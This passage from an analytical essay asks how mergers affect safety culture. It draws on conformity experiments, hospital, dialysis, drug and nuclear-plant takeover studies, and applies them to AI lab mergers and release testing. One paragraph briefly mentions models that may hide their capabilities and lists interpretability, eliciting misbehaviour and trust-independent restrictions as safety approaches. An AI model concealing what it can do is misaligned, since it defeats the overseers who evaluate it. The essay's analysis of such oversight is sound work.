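Even without these social pressures, a merger changes how often cautious people have a say. Suppose that Lab A has 400 staff, of whom 70% are cautious, and Lab B has 2,000, of whom 15% are. The merged lab has 580 cautious people among 2,400, or 24%. Each lab decides on releases through a committee of five drawn at random from its staff.

| Chance that the committee has | Lab A | Lab B | Merged lab |
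|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious majority | 84% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| At least one cautious member | 99.8% | 56% | 75% |

The first row applies if the committee decides by majority, and the second if any one member can block a release. Under either rule, decisions become less cautious for Lab A's former models and more cautious for Lab B's. Whether the merger seems to have harmed or improved safety therefore depends on which lab an observer watches.

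The decision rule matters more than the number of cautious staff. Giving each member a veto raises the merged lab's figure from 9.5% to 75%. To reach 75% by majority vote, the lab would need about 1,540 cautious staff instead of 580.

The rule also determines whether the merger increases caution overall. Suppose that before the merger the two labs released models in proportion to their staff, with Lab B releasing five in every six. Under majority rule, the share of releases decided by a cautious majority then falls from 16% to 9.5%, because the merger spreads Lab A's cautious people across committees where others outvote them. If one member can block a release, the share that faces a possible veto rises from 63% to 75%, because the same people now sit on committees that would otherwise have had no cautious member.

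A veto has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. A single member could block a safe and useful model, and managers who find that intolerable will want to abolish the rule or choose the members themselves. In practice, a veto's independence depends on who appoints and pays the people who hold it.

The example leaves out several other things that a merger could change:

- **Selection.** If managers fill all five seats with former Lab B staff, the figures go back to Lab B's, 2.7% and 56%. If they reserve two seats for former Lab A staff, the chance of a cautious majority rises to 21%.
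- **Fear.** If half of the cautious members keep quiet, the chance of a majority that speaks up falls from 9.5% to 1.5%, and the chance that someone uses the veto falls from 75% to 47%.
- **Departures.** If half of Lab A's cautious staff leave after the merger, the two figures fall to 5.4% and 66%.

Fear does more damage than departures in these cases, partly because it also affects Lab B's cautious staff. A veto protects a cautious minority from being outvoted only if someone is willing to use it.

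### The value of one ally

People are much more willing to speak up when someone else does. On Lab A's five-member committee, a cautious member has a less than 1% chance of being the only one. In the merged lab, that chance is 33%. The merger is an improvement for a cautious member from Lab B, whose chance of being alone used to be 52%.

The psychologist Solomon Asch studied this situation in the early 1950s. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how he seated one volunteer with seven actors and asked the group which of several lines matched another in length. On many trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer, and the volunteers went along with them about a third of the time. When 37 other volunteers wrote their answers privately, the error rate was below 0.7%. Even people who never gave in often felt the need to justify themselves without being asked.

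In a 1955 article, Asch reported that volunteers made only a quarter as many errors when one actor gave the right answer as they did against a unanimous group. If this ally switched to the majority's side partway through, errors rose back to about their original level, but they rose less if the ally left the room, supposedly for an appointment. If the same is true in an AI lab, a respected safety researcher who starts defending a fast schedule after a merger may silence more people than one who resigns.

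Asch's basic finding has held up well. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 participants in 2023 and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They found similar conformity in political opinions, which are closer than line lengths to a judgement about how much testing is enough. Compared with Asch's volunteers, an engineer may find it easier to dissent because of their expertise and possible duty to object, but harder because they can't check the answer by looking at it and will have to work with the majority the next day.

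Allies matter even more when each person waits for others to go first. VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that threshold models assume a person's willingness to break a norm depends on how many others have already broken it. Suppose six researchers are worried about a model. The first will object alone, the second once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on, so all six end up objecting. If the second researcher leaves the company, the third sees only one objection and stays silent, as does everyone after. The departure cuts the number of objections from six to one, though a survey of private opinion would barely change.

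*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested such a model in laboratory societies whose members' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of them. When members chose the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. This fits Li and Van den Steen's theory that people can enforce norms they don't believe in. The participants who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. Such people may also be more willing than most to leave after a merger, although the experiment did not test this.

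### How large a minority has to be

Some minorities can change what everyone else regards as normal, even if the majority doesn't agree with them at first. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, measured how large such a minority has to be. They put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Nobody could see the rest of the group, but every group soon settled on one name.

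Then a committed minority working for the experimenters began to use a different name and never gave it up. In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25% of the members, only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where it made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

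The sharp threshold follows from how people learn. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, each person remembers about the last 12 names that partners used and picks the most common. While everyone else still uses the old name, a 15% minority's name has a 0.07% chance of making up more than half of the names a person remembers. For a 25% minority, the chance is 1.4%, about 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely, and when the minority is larger than roughly 24.2%, everyone usually ends up switching.

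The merged lab in the example is 24% cautious, almost exactly at this threshold, while Lab B was far below it. This match means little, because the rule applies to people who never compromise, and few employees are like that. If it did apply here, Lab A's incautious 30% should already have overturned its culture.

The threshold also depends on circumstances, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. If people in their model remember only the last four interactions, a minority of a little over 10% is enough, and if they remember 100, it takes 40%. Less than 10% can change the convention if the others would find the new one twice as rewarding. If they find the old one twice as rewarding, the minority has to be larger, though it can still win. Extra testing takes up Lab B staff's time and might reduce their bonuses, so a cautious minority there would be working against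 the other staff's preferences.

Newer studies mostly confirm that a threshold exists but differ on where it lies. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives the typical range as 20% to 30%. In simulations from *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, minorities below 19% never succeeded in the time available and those above 25% succeeded quickly. Between those sizes, the outcome depended on how many of the others were willing to explore. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modelled people who meet in groups instead of pairs and found that a very small minority can sometimes be enough. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a committed minority could also flip a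 convention among language models, but it had to be larger when the models were already inclined towards the existing convention.

The bigger difficulty with applying any of this to safety is that Centola's participants earned money only by matching one another, and it didn't matter which name they agreed on. A release decision can be right or wrong whatever the majority thinks, and the people making it don't have equal power. The participants also couldn't tell who belonged to the minority, whereas everyone in a merged lab knows who came from where.

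That last difference may be decisive. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar game with about 800 Americans around the 2020 presidential election. Each group began with 12 Republicans or 12 Democrats, who earned more when they chose the same button as their partner. In some groups, the buttons showed neutral symbols. In others, they showed a triumphant Donald Trump and a triumphant Joe Biden, and each of these groups settled on its own party's candidate.

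Once a group had a norm, the experimenters changed the payments for about half its members so that switching always earned them more. With neutral symbols, switching spread well beyond that half, reaching on average 69% of the largest possible spread. With the candidates' pictures, which had no effect on what anyone could earn, it didn't spread at all on average, and the groups remained in a disagreement that cost their members money.

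Loyalty to a former employer is surely weaker than loyalty to a party in an election year, so the effect should be smaller in a merged lab. But if three months of testing becomes known as Lab A's practice, staff from Lab B may resist it for reasons unrelated to its merits, even if well over a quarter of the company supports it.

Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between a choice and an identity before promoting the choice. A merged lab might do this by designing a new testing procedure jointly instead of extending Lab A's existing one. A management consultant gave Weber and Camerer similar advice for a different reason. If people from both firms work together on a new task, neither side can rely on its old shorthand. Neither Ehret and colleagues nor Weber and Camerer tested these remedies.

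## Patient outcomes before and after hospital and dialysis takeovers

The largest samples of real takeovers come from healthcare. Chains and hospital groups in the United States have bought well over a thousand clinics and hospitals, and insurance records show how many patients died, caught an infection or had to be readmitted. The staff of these organisations had careers at stake and made decisions that could kill people, whereas the students in Weber and Camerer's experiment only had to agree on names for photographs.

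### How difference-in-differences works

*Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 rural American hospitals that merged between 2009 and 2016 with 266 that stayed independent. At the merged hospitals, the share of heart-attack patients who died in hospital fell from 9.4% before the merger to 5.0% afterwards. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the estimated effect of the mergers would be the whole fall of 4.4 percentage points.

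But at the independent hospitals the share also fell, from 7.9% to 6.3%, or 1.6 points. If the merged hospitals had followed the same trend, their death rate would have fallen from 9.4% to 7.8%. It fell to 5.0% instead, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that merging prevented 2.8 deaths per 100 heart-attack patients. After adjusting for differences between patients, hospitals and communities, Jiang and colleagues estimated the effect at 1.8 points in the first year, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 2.8.

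Jiang and colleagues tested the assumption of a shared trend by checking whether the groups moved in parallel before the mergers, and found no sign that they hadn't. The test can't settle the matter, because the merged hospitals started with a higher death rate, and organisations that have had a few bad years often improve even without a merger. Half of the hospitals also treated seven or fewer heart-attack patients in the first year after merging, and with seven patients a single death changes the annual death rate by 14 percentage points.

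The study covered six conditions. Merged hospitals improved more on heart-attack deaths in each of the first four years, on heart failure by the third year, and on stroke and pneumonia by the fifth. The study found no clear difference for gastrointestinal bleeding, broken hips or complications after planned surgery. Jiang and colleagues suggest that small hospitals gained money, expertise and electronic records from their new partners.

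When Jiang and colleagues counted patients by where they lived instead of by which hospital treated them, the improvement disappeared for every condition except heart failure. The effect may have become too diluted to see, since some local people use other hospitals. But the merged hospitals may also have sent their sickest patients elsewhere, which would lower their own death rates without saving anyone. That might make their patient numbers fall faster, but Jiang and colleagues checked for this and didn't find it.

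### The average hospital takeover

In *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (2020), Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues compared 246 urban and rural American hospitals that changed hands between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that kept the same owner, allowing for trends in each state. They excluded hospitals within five miles of an acquired one from the comparison group, because the deal might have affected them too. The table gives their estimates for the third year after the takeover.

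| Measure | Change at acquired hospitals, relative to the others | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ratings of their experience | Down 0.17 standard deviations | Down 0.26 to down 0.07 |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Down 0.03 percentage points | Down 0.20 to up 0.14 |
| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | Down 0.10 percentage points | Down 0.53 to up 0.34 |
| Use of recommended treatments | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Up 0.05 to up 0.38 |

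The fall in patients' ratings is equivalent to a hospital dropping from the 50th percentile to the 41st. It grew steadily over four years, so temporary disruption is an unlikely explanation. The test of earlier trends showed that almost all of the rise in recommended treatments came before the takeovers, so Beaulieu and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

About 6.5% of patients at the comparison hospitals died within 30 days, and the margin of error for deaths is narrow enough relative to that rate to make a large average effect unlikely in either direction. But the average would also be zero if half of all buyers raised the death rate by one percentage point and the other half lowered it by one. Beaulieu and colleagues therefore grouped the buyers by their earlier performance. Most of the fall in patients' ratings came from takeovers by hospitals that already had poor ratings, and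 takeovers by the best hospitals brought no matching gain. Beaulieu and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that poor management or staffing practices can spread from the buyer to the hospital it acquires.

Selection is a problem in all these studies because managers may agree to a merger when they foresee trouble or success that outsiders can't. Mergers in England partly avoid this problem. Between 1997 and 2006, the government arranged mergers involving 112 of England's 223 general hospitals. Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper (2012), in *Can governments do it better?*, point out that politics influenced which hospitals merged. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so mergers were less likely where the parliamentary seat was closely contested. How closely a seat is contested should have little to do with the local hospital's future performance, so the unmerged hospitals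 are a fairer comparison.

Gaynor and colleagues matched merged hospitals with similar ones that never merged and followed them from two years before the merger to four years after. They combined the merging hospitals' earlier records so that a gain at one couldn't hide a loss at the other. The merged hospitals treated fewer patients and employed fewer staff. Their finances got worse, waiting times rose, output per worker stayed the same, and clinical quality showed no sign of improving.

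These English mergers resemble an AI company's internal merger more closely than the American takeovers do, because the state owned the hospitals before and after. But they also removed competitors, reducing the typical local market from seven hospitals to five. OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety teams removed no competitors, so the comparison is only partial.

### Two mergers in detail

In 2000, Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, which ran two hospitals near Chicago, bought a third, Highland Park. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, challenged the deal, and the company replied that Highland Park's care had improved. Romano and Balan (2010), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Quality Effects of the Acquisition*, tested that claim by comparing Highland Park with other hospitals in the Chicago area. They weren't neutral, since Romano had testified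 for the regulator and Balan worked there, but they published results both for and against the company's claim.

Deaths from heart attacks at Highland Park rose by 2.2 points relative to the other hospitals on one measure, but fell by 3.5 points on another that treated transferred patients differently. Either change could have been due to chance, and Romano and Balan suspected a software error. Pressure sores became less common at Highland Park, while injuries to babies during birth became more common. Romano and Balan concluded that an overall improvement was unlikely, and the judge agreed. A single merger seldom involves enough patients to support a much stronger conclusion, even with a control group.

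The results were more worrying at Evanston, the buyer's main hospital, where death rates rose relative to the other hospitals by 3.1 points for pneumonia and 4.9 points for stroke, both more than chance would easily explain. Romano and Balan caution that these increases may have had nothing to do with the merger. But the company had set up a heart-surgery programme at Highland Park largely with resources from its other two hospitals, so they considered whether this had improved care at Highland Park while worsening it at the other two. An AI lab that lends its best safety testers to a lab it has just bought similarly risks weakening its own safety testing.

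A merger in New York had a much better result. In January 2016, the university hospital system NYU Langone took over Lutheran Medical Center, a 450-bed Brooklyn hospital with little money and poor death rates. Wang, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration*, describe what the new owner changed:

- It replaced clinical leaders who had worked part-time alongside private practices with full-time employed doctors.
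- It moved the hospital onto its own electronic records and accounting system.
- It eventually set the same quality targets as at its other hospitals and displayed results on shared dashboards.
- It strengthened the committees that look for the causes of errors, and reviewed more cases.

This was absorption in the sense used earlier, and the buyer's practices were stricter than the ones they replaced. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 2.6% to 1.9%. Wang and colleagues had no other hospital for comparison, so they projected the hospital's earlier trend forward and compared the later figures with it. By the end of the third year, the risk-adjusted death rate was 1.2%, rather than the almost 2% projected from the earlier trend.

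The odds of dying jumped by 48% immediately after the merger, then fell month by month. The published estimates imply that they took roughly a year to return to the old trend. Wang and colleagues say that quality often dips briefly after a major change, such as the introduction of electronic records. If integrating two AI labs causes a similar dip, the risk would be highest in the months just after the deal, when the merged lab may also be most eager to release something.

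The evidence that the merger caused the long-term improvement is weaker than the size of the improvement suggests. Anything that reduced deaths across New York after 2016 would be credited to the merger. The hospital also had unusually poor results beforehand, so it had more room to improve than most. Planned admissions, which are usually less risky than emergencies, rose from 29% of the total to 34%. Wang and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but the new record system may have changed how staff recorded those differences. The study also counts the first eight months of NYU Langone's ownership as "before", and all its authors work for NYU Langone. They acknowledge that they can't tell which of the many changes mattered.

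### How dialysis clinics adopted their buyers' practices

The best evidence on what a buyer changes comes from dialysis. People whose kidneys have failed typically visit a clinic three times a week, where a machine cleans their blood for three to four hours. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2020) studies more than 1,200 independent American clinics that large chains bought between 1998 and 2010. Its data cover nearly a million patients and include drug doses, test results and staffing, so they show both what the clinics did and how the patients fared.

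Medicare, the public insurer that covered most of these patients, paid a flat rate for each dialysis session but paid for injected drugs by the unit. A clinic could therefore earn more by giving more of the anaemia drug Epogen, although high doses can raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. It could also bill for more by using Venofer instead of Ferrlecit, an interchangeable iron drug that came in smaller vials, because Medicare paid for the whole vial even if staff threw most of it away. A clinic that needed 100 mg could take 25 mg from each of four Venofer vials and bill for 400 mg.

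| Average in the data | Never acquired | Acquired clinics, before | Acquired clinics, after | Always owned by a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epogen per session (units) | 4,496 | 4,729 | 6,223 | 6,260 |
| Venofer per session (mg) | 8.0 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Ferrlecit per session (mg) | 6.5 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Nurses per technician | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Patients per employee | 4.14 | 4.75 | 5.84 | 5.52 |

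In every row, the acquired clinics ended up close to the chains. These are raw averages, so they partly reflect changes in medicine over the period. Venofer, for example, only reached the market in 2000. In their main estimates, Eliason and colleagues compare each clinic before and after its takeover and adjust for the date. They find that a takeover increased the number of patients per employee by 11.7% and reduced the ratio of nurses to technicians, who have less training and lower pay, by about 15%.

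Their main estimate is that Epogen doses rose by 129%, far more than the increase of about a third in the table. The gap probably arises because they analyse the logarithm of the dose, which gives great weight to patients who went from no Epogen to some. Doses clearly rose, though. They showed no upward trend before the takeovers, climbed for about six months afterwards and then levelled off. It is unlikely that so many clinics were already about to raise their doses when a chain bought them.

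Patients mostly did worse after takeovers. They were 4.2% more likely to go into hospital in a given month, and 10% more likely to go in with a blood infection, which clinics can help prevent by cleaning the machines properly. New patients were 8.5% less likely to receive a kidney transplant or join the waiting list within a year. Their chance of surviving the first year, about 75% on average, fell by 1.3 percentage points. But slightly more patients had enough waste removed from their blood.

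The findings on survival and transplants are less certain than the rest. Without an adjustment for patients' characteristics, the fall in one-year survival shrinks to 0.7 points and could be due to chance, and the effect on transplants also weakens. New patients' records showed slightly better health after the takeovers. If these patients really were healthier, the unadjusted figures understate the harm, as Eliason and colleagues argue. But if clinics just recorded fewer illnesses under their new owners, the adjusted figures overstate it. The adjustment barely changes the results for drugs and hospital stays.

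### Competition, culture or money

A takeover can lower quality by removing a competitor. Romano and Balan explain that when an insurer like Medicare fixes the price, a hospital with fewer rivals can benefit only by spending less on quality. Reduced competition cannot explain the changes after dialysis takeovers, because Eliason and colleagues found much the same changes where the takeover left local competition untouched, including in areas with only one clinic. Patients also rarely switched clinics. In any given month, more than 98% stayed, and a takeover didn't make them more likely to leave.

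The dialysis takeovers show that a change of management alone can have large effects, which makes them unusually relevant to deals that removed no competitor, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI.

The chains' manuals set each clinic's procedures, and doses became more predictable after a takeover. Patients' recorded characteristics explained 11% of the variation in Epogen doses before the takeovers and 18% afterwards. Eliason and colleagues had earlier seen signs of the same process in long-term care hospitals, which adopted their buyers' policies on when to discharge patients.

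It is harder to tell whether the takeovers changed the clinics' culture or only their incentives. Chains got volume discounts on Epogen. At the chains' doses, an independent clinic would have made only 55% as much profit on the drug as a chain did, so it gave up less profit by using lower doses. About half of the extra profit after a takeover came from Epogen. A small AI lab's caution may likewise depend partly on how little it would gain from an earlier release, and that gain can rise immediately if a company with a billion customers buys the lab.

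Money isn't the whole explanation, because an independent clinic could have replaced nurses with technicians without any discount. Clinics that had been non-profit also changed in broadly the same ways as those that had been for-profit, although the non-profits raised their drug doses more. Whatever the causes, the chains could issue a manual and hire different people without having to persuade anyone that their way was better. A lab's three-month testing rule could disappear in the same way within half a year.

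At least one person objected through outside channels. In 2015, a company accused of deliberately wasting the iron drug settled a whistleblower's lawsuit for $450 million. Medicare had changed its payment rules four years earlier, which removed much of the reason to overuse these drugs.

### When the buyer is an investor

A private equity firm buys companies with investors' money, usually to sell them later at a profit. It can pass on its way of managing costs to a hospital it buys, but it has no clinical habits to pass on because it doesn't treat patients. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that such firms bought with 259 similar hospitals, using about 4.8 million Medicare hospital stays between 2009 and 2019.

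Harm to patients in hospital rose by 25.4% at the acquired hospitals relative to the comparison hospitals, mainly because of falls and bloodstream infections from tubes in large veins. Infections after surgery remained rare but doubled at the acquired hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, even though those hospitals did 8% less surgery (Medical Xpress, 2023). Kannan and colleagues suggest that staffing cuts may be responsible, according to Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*. That would fit the dialysis results, but it is an inference from what private equity firms have done elsewhere.

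Deaths in hospital fell slightly relative to the comparison group, but mortality 30 days after discharge did not differ. Kannan and colleagues point out that the acquired hospitals transferred more patients to other hospitals. Deaths after a transfer don't count toward the first hospital's total. The studies of rural hospitals and of the Brooklyn merger also rely on deaths in hospital, so their good results need to be checked for the effect of transfers too. A merged AI lab could create a similar false impression of improvement if it reported fewer safety incidents because it had moved its riskiest work to a partner or contractor.

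### Fewer employers to choose from

Mergers can also affect how easily staff can leave. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021), Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt studied this by looking at pay after American hospital mergers. Wages grew more slowly after mergers that greatly increased the concentration of local employers, but only for workers whose skills were tied to the industry, such as nurses. Wage growth did not slow after mergers between hospitals in different areas. Strong unions reduced the effect.

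This is what one would expect if threatening to leave had become less effective, since managers had less need to pay people to stay. The study doesn't show that nurses also became quieter about unsafe care, but a nurse who can't easily get a raise by threatening to leave probably can't get a dangerous practice changed that way either. Safety researchers who need access to unreleased frontier models are in a similar position. They can move to another city more easily than a nurse with a family can, but that helps only if another lab there is hiring.

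### Why the buyer matters

Hospital mergers have small or mixed effects on average, but averaging over many buyers hides changes that go in different directions. Where researchers can see how the buyer worked before the takeover, the acquired organisation often became more like it. Dialysis clinics came to resemble the chains that bought them, hospitals bought by poorly rated groups got worse ratings, and the Brooklyn hospital adopted a stronger system's targets.

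Good practices may spread less easily than bad ones. Beaulieu and colleagues found no general benefit from excellent buyers, and the improvement in Brooklyn took new leaders, new records and three years of work, whereas a buyer can cut the number of nurses with one decision. If the same is true of AI labs, a careful buyer would have to work hard to make a careless lab safer, but a less careful one could undo a lab's good habits just by applying its usual schedule.

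Romano and Balan's advice for judging a hospital merger in advance would also suit AI lab mergers. They recommend comparing the partners' records before the deal and looking for specific practices that the buyer already follows and is likely to introduce at the hospital it acquires. They also treat a buyer's failure to improve an earlier acquisition as a warning sign. For a lab, the equivalent questions are how long the buyer tests its own models, who there can delay a release, and what happened to the last safety team it took over.

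Patient outcomes are only an indirect measure of safety culture, because death rates also depend on equipment, money, staffing and the patients themselves. A merged hospital could save more heart-attack patients with a new machine while its nurses grew more afraid to report mistakes. None of these studies recorded whether anyone at the acquired clinics and hospitals objected to the changes, or what happened to those who did. Researchers have to interview staff or rely on official inquiries to find that out. In dialysis, the fall in the number of nurses relative to technicians could mean that the people best qualified to question a dose had left, or that they stayed and nobody listened, and billing records would not show which.

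## Large-sample studies of drug companies and nuclear plants

Unlike dialysis clinics, which do routine work, drug companies and AI labs spend heavily on uncertain research that depends on scarce specialists. Economists have followed thousands of drug projects through changes of ownership, but they mostly measured how much research continued, which is only indirect evidence about safety. Studies of American nuclear plants measured safety more directly and found no sign that a wave of plant sales made it worse.

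### Buying a drug to stop it

In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms. Another firm began developing a synthetic competitor for the American market. Questcor bought the US rights to the competitor in 2013 and never developed it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use the title phrase for purchases made to end a project that might have competed with the buyer's own products.

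Suppose a company earns $80 million from a drug. A start-up is working on a substitute that would cost $50 million to finish and bring in $100 million, of which $60 million would come out of the older drug's sales. The start-up would finish the substitute. If the company owned the project, finishing it would add only $40 million to its income, less than the cost, so it would drop the project. It would still pay up to $60 million for the project to protect its existing sales, which is more than the $50 million the project is worth to the start-up.

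To find out how often this happens, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. Their database tracked each project's progress even if its owner changed. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. Companies bought 22% of the projects, and nearly a quarter of those overlapped.

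After a purchase, drug projects similar to the buyer's own were 23.4% less likely to show any development activity in a given year than those whose buyers had nothing similar. The two groups had followed the same pattern before the purchases. The drop came mainly from projects that stopped immediately and permanently. It was concentrated where the buyer had the most to lose from a new rival because it had few competitors or a patent with many years left.

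Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. The result held for firms with a single drug, so buyers keeping only the best of several projects can't fully explain it. It also seems unlikely that buyers were picking up failing projects cheaply for their technology or scientists. The overlapping projects hadn't been slowing down beforehand, buyers didn't seem to reuse the technology, and only 22% of the acquired firms' inventors ended up working for the buyer. The researchers estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the purchases in the sample were killer acquisitions, so the great majority had other motives.

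Two frontier labs overlap far more than most drug companies do, since both train general-purpose models. In one version of Gan's model, a merger reduces the danger mainly by ending one of the two labs' development programmes, and the drug results suggest that buyers sometimes end overlapping work. But a buyer could also decide that two teams testing models for hidden behaviour are duplicates, and close one.

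Purchases of overlapping drug firms clustered just below the price at which companies must notify American competition authorities. AI companies that hire a lab's staff and license its technology also avoid a merger filing. But in those deals the buyer usually wants the staff, so a much larger share of them is likely to move than the 22% of drug inventors who did.

### Less research, even at rivals

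*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) studied mergers between competing drug companies in Europe. It used propensity score matching, which compares merged firms with others that had seemed about equally likely to merge but didn't. Patenting and research spending fell substantially at the merged firms and at rivals that had not merged. Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*, which covers earlier work by Haucap and Stiebale, reports a fall of more than 20% at rivals within four years.

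This slowdown is bad for patients waiting for new drugs, but in Gan's model a similar slowdown makes a merger of AI labs safer. Haucap and colleagues provide some evidence from the drug industry that rivals can slow down too. But their totals don't separate research that speeds up a product from research that looks for its faults. An AI lab that cut all its research by a fifth would do a fifth less safety research.

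*An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, an article from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, however, reports a large positive association between acquisitions and the chance that a drug reaches the market. This may not contradict Cunningham and colleagues' findings, because more than three-quarters of the acquired projects in their data didn't overlap with the buyer's own, and a large company may be better at getting such drugs through trials. Buyers also look for drugs that are likely to succeed, so the association may partly reflect what they chose to buy.

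### Fewer parallel paths

As the drug industry merged into fewer large companies, its research became less productive. Comanor and Scherer (2013), in *Mergers and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, accept that this doesn't prove mergers caused the decline, since some companies merge to disguise research that is already failing. But they also argue that mergers could make it worse by reducing the number of approaches companies try. When nobody knows which approach to a disease will work, the best strategy is to try several at once.

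Suppose four companies each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 34%. If the four merge into two, and each merged company keeps one approach, the chance falls to 19%. To make up for the approach it dropped, each merged company would have to raise the other's chance of success from 10% to 19%. A merged company could keep both, but Comanor and Scherer point to data showing that companies run few parallel programmes internally.

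Both economists had earlier run the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics. In *Comments Submitted to the Federal Trade Commission*, they objected to the Pfizer-Wyeth and Merck-Schering-Plough mergers, which they expected to slow innovation further.

The argument also applies to AI safety, where nobody yet has a fully reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. One lab might study the model's internal workings, another might try to get it to misbehave, and a third might design restrictions that hold even if the model can't be trusted. A merger that ends one of these programmes could remove the only one that would have worked. The loss would be much smaller if both labs already used the same methods, and the merger could help if one lab had kept a good method secret from the other.

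Losing a parallel path also affects dissent, because a researcher who distrusts their lab's favourite safety test has one fewer place to try another.

### What patents and approvals leave out

These drug studies counted patents, spending, active projects and new drugs. None measured whether staff felt able to raise concerns or whether medicines became more dangerous, so any conclusions about safety culture have to be inferred. A buyer might stop a project because it is worried about side effects or because it wants to protect its own sales, and the pattern that Cunningham and colleagues found fits the sales explanation better.

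Even research on the wider effects of mergers can give safety little attention. Haucap and Stiebale (2023), in *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, review studies of innovation, product variety and sustainability. Bonaimé and Wang (2022), in *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation*, examine outcomes more closely related to safety. They found that drug mergers raised prices by about 2% for a year where they reduced competition. The mergers also led to changes in labelling and manufacturing, but not to more new drugs. These changes are not a clear measure of safety, because a company may change a label to add a warning or just to advertise another use, and may change a manufacturing process to make it safer or just to cut costs.

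Recalls, failed factory inspections and reports of side effects would be better measures. But recalls and side-effect reports, like incident reports in hospitals, also depend on how willing people are to admit mistakes. Inspections depend less on the company's openness, although they vary in number and strictness.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

The strongest evidence that consolidation can be compatible with safety comes from American nuclear power. For four decades, regulated utilities owned all the country's commercial reactors, and few had more than one or two. Regulators set prices that covered a utility's costs, so the utility lost little when a reactor stood idle. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent producers, whose income depended on how much electricity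 they generated. By 2009, three companies ran about a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing the sold plants with those that utilities kept. Hausman explains in a summary of the work that, after the sales, the sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. All these estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

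Later work casts doubt on part of the improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a replication by Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai, corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a 2019 comment. The replication weakens the claim that the sales made plants safer, but it doesn't show that the sales made plants more dangerous, and it concerns only one of Hausman's measures.

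The new owners also ran their reactors much more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011) used 40 years of monthly records to compare sold reactors with the rest. It found that output rose by about 10 percentage points, mostly because shutdowns were fewer and shorter (summarised in NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, 2011). *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the rise in output with more years of data.

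Davis and Wolfram also found that automatic emergency shutdowns, which occurred 0.73 times per reactor per year, became less common after the sales. The fall could have been due to chance, but the estimate was precise enough to make an increase of more than 5% unlikely.

Buyers had little chance to pick the reactors that were easiest to improve, because state policy largely determined which ones went on sale. In every state except Michigan, either all the reactors changed hands or none did. A bigger worry is that utilities later sold seven of the ten reactors that had shut down for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and those seven might have recovered under any owner. When Davis and Wolfram allowed for these shutdowns, the gain in output shrank somewhat but remained large.

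### Why safety didn't suffer

Specialist owners may have spread good practice. Refuelling happens about every 18 months, so a utility with one reactor may rely on contractors, while a company with several can keep its own trained crew busy. Davis and Wolfram describe how FirstEnergy, which brought together three plants that had each worked in their own way, held a call at 7:30 every morning to discuss possible problems.

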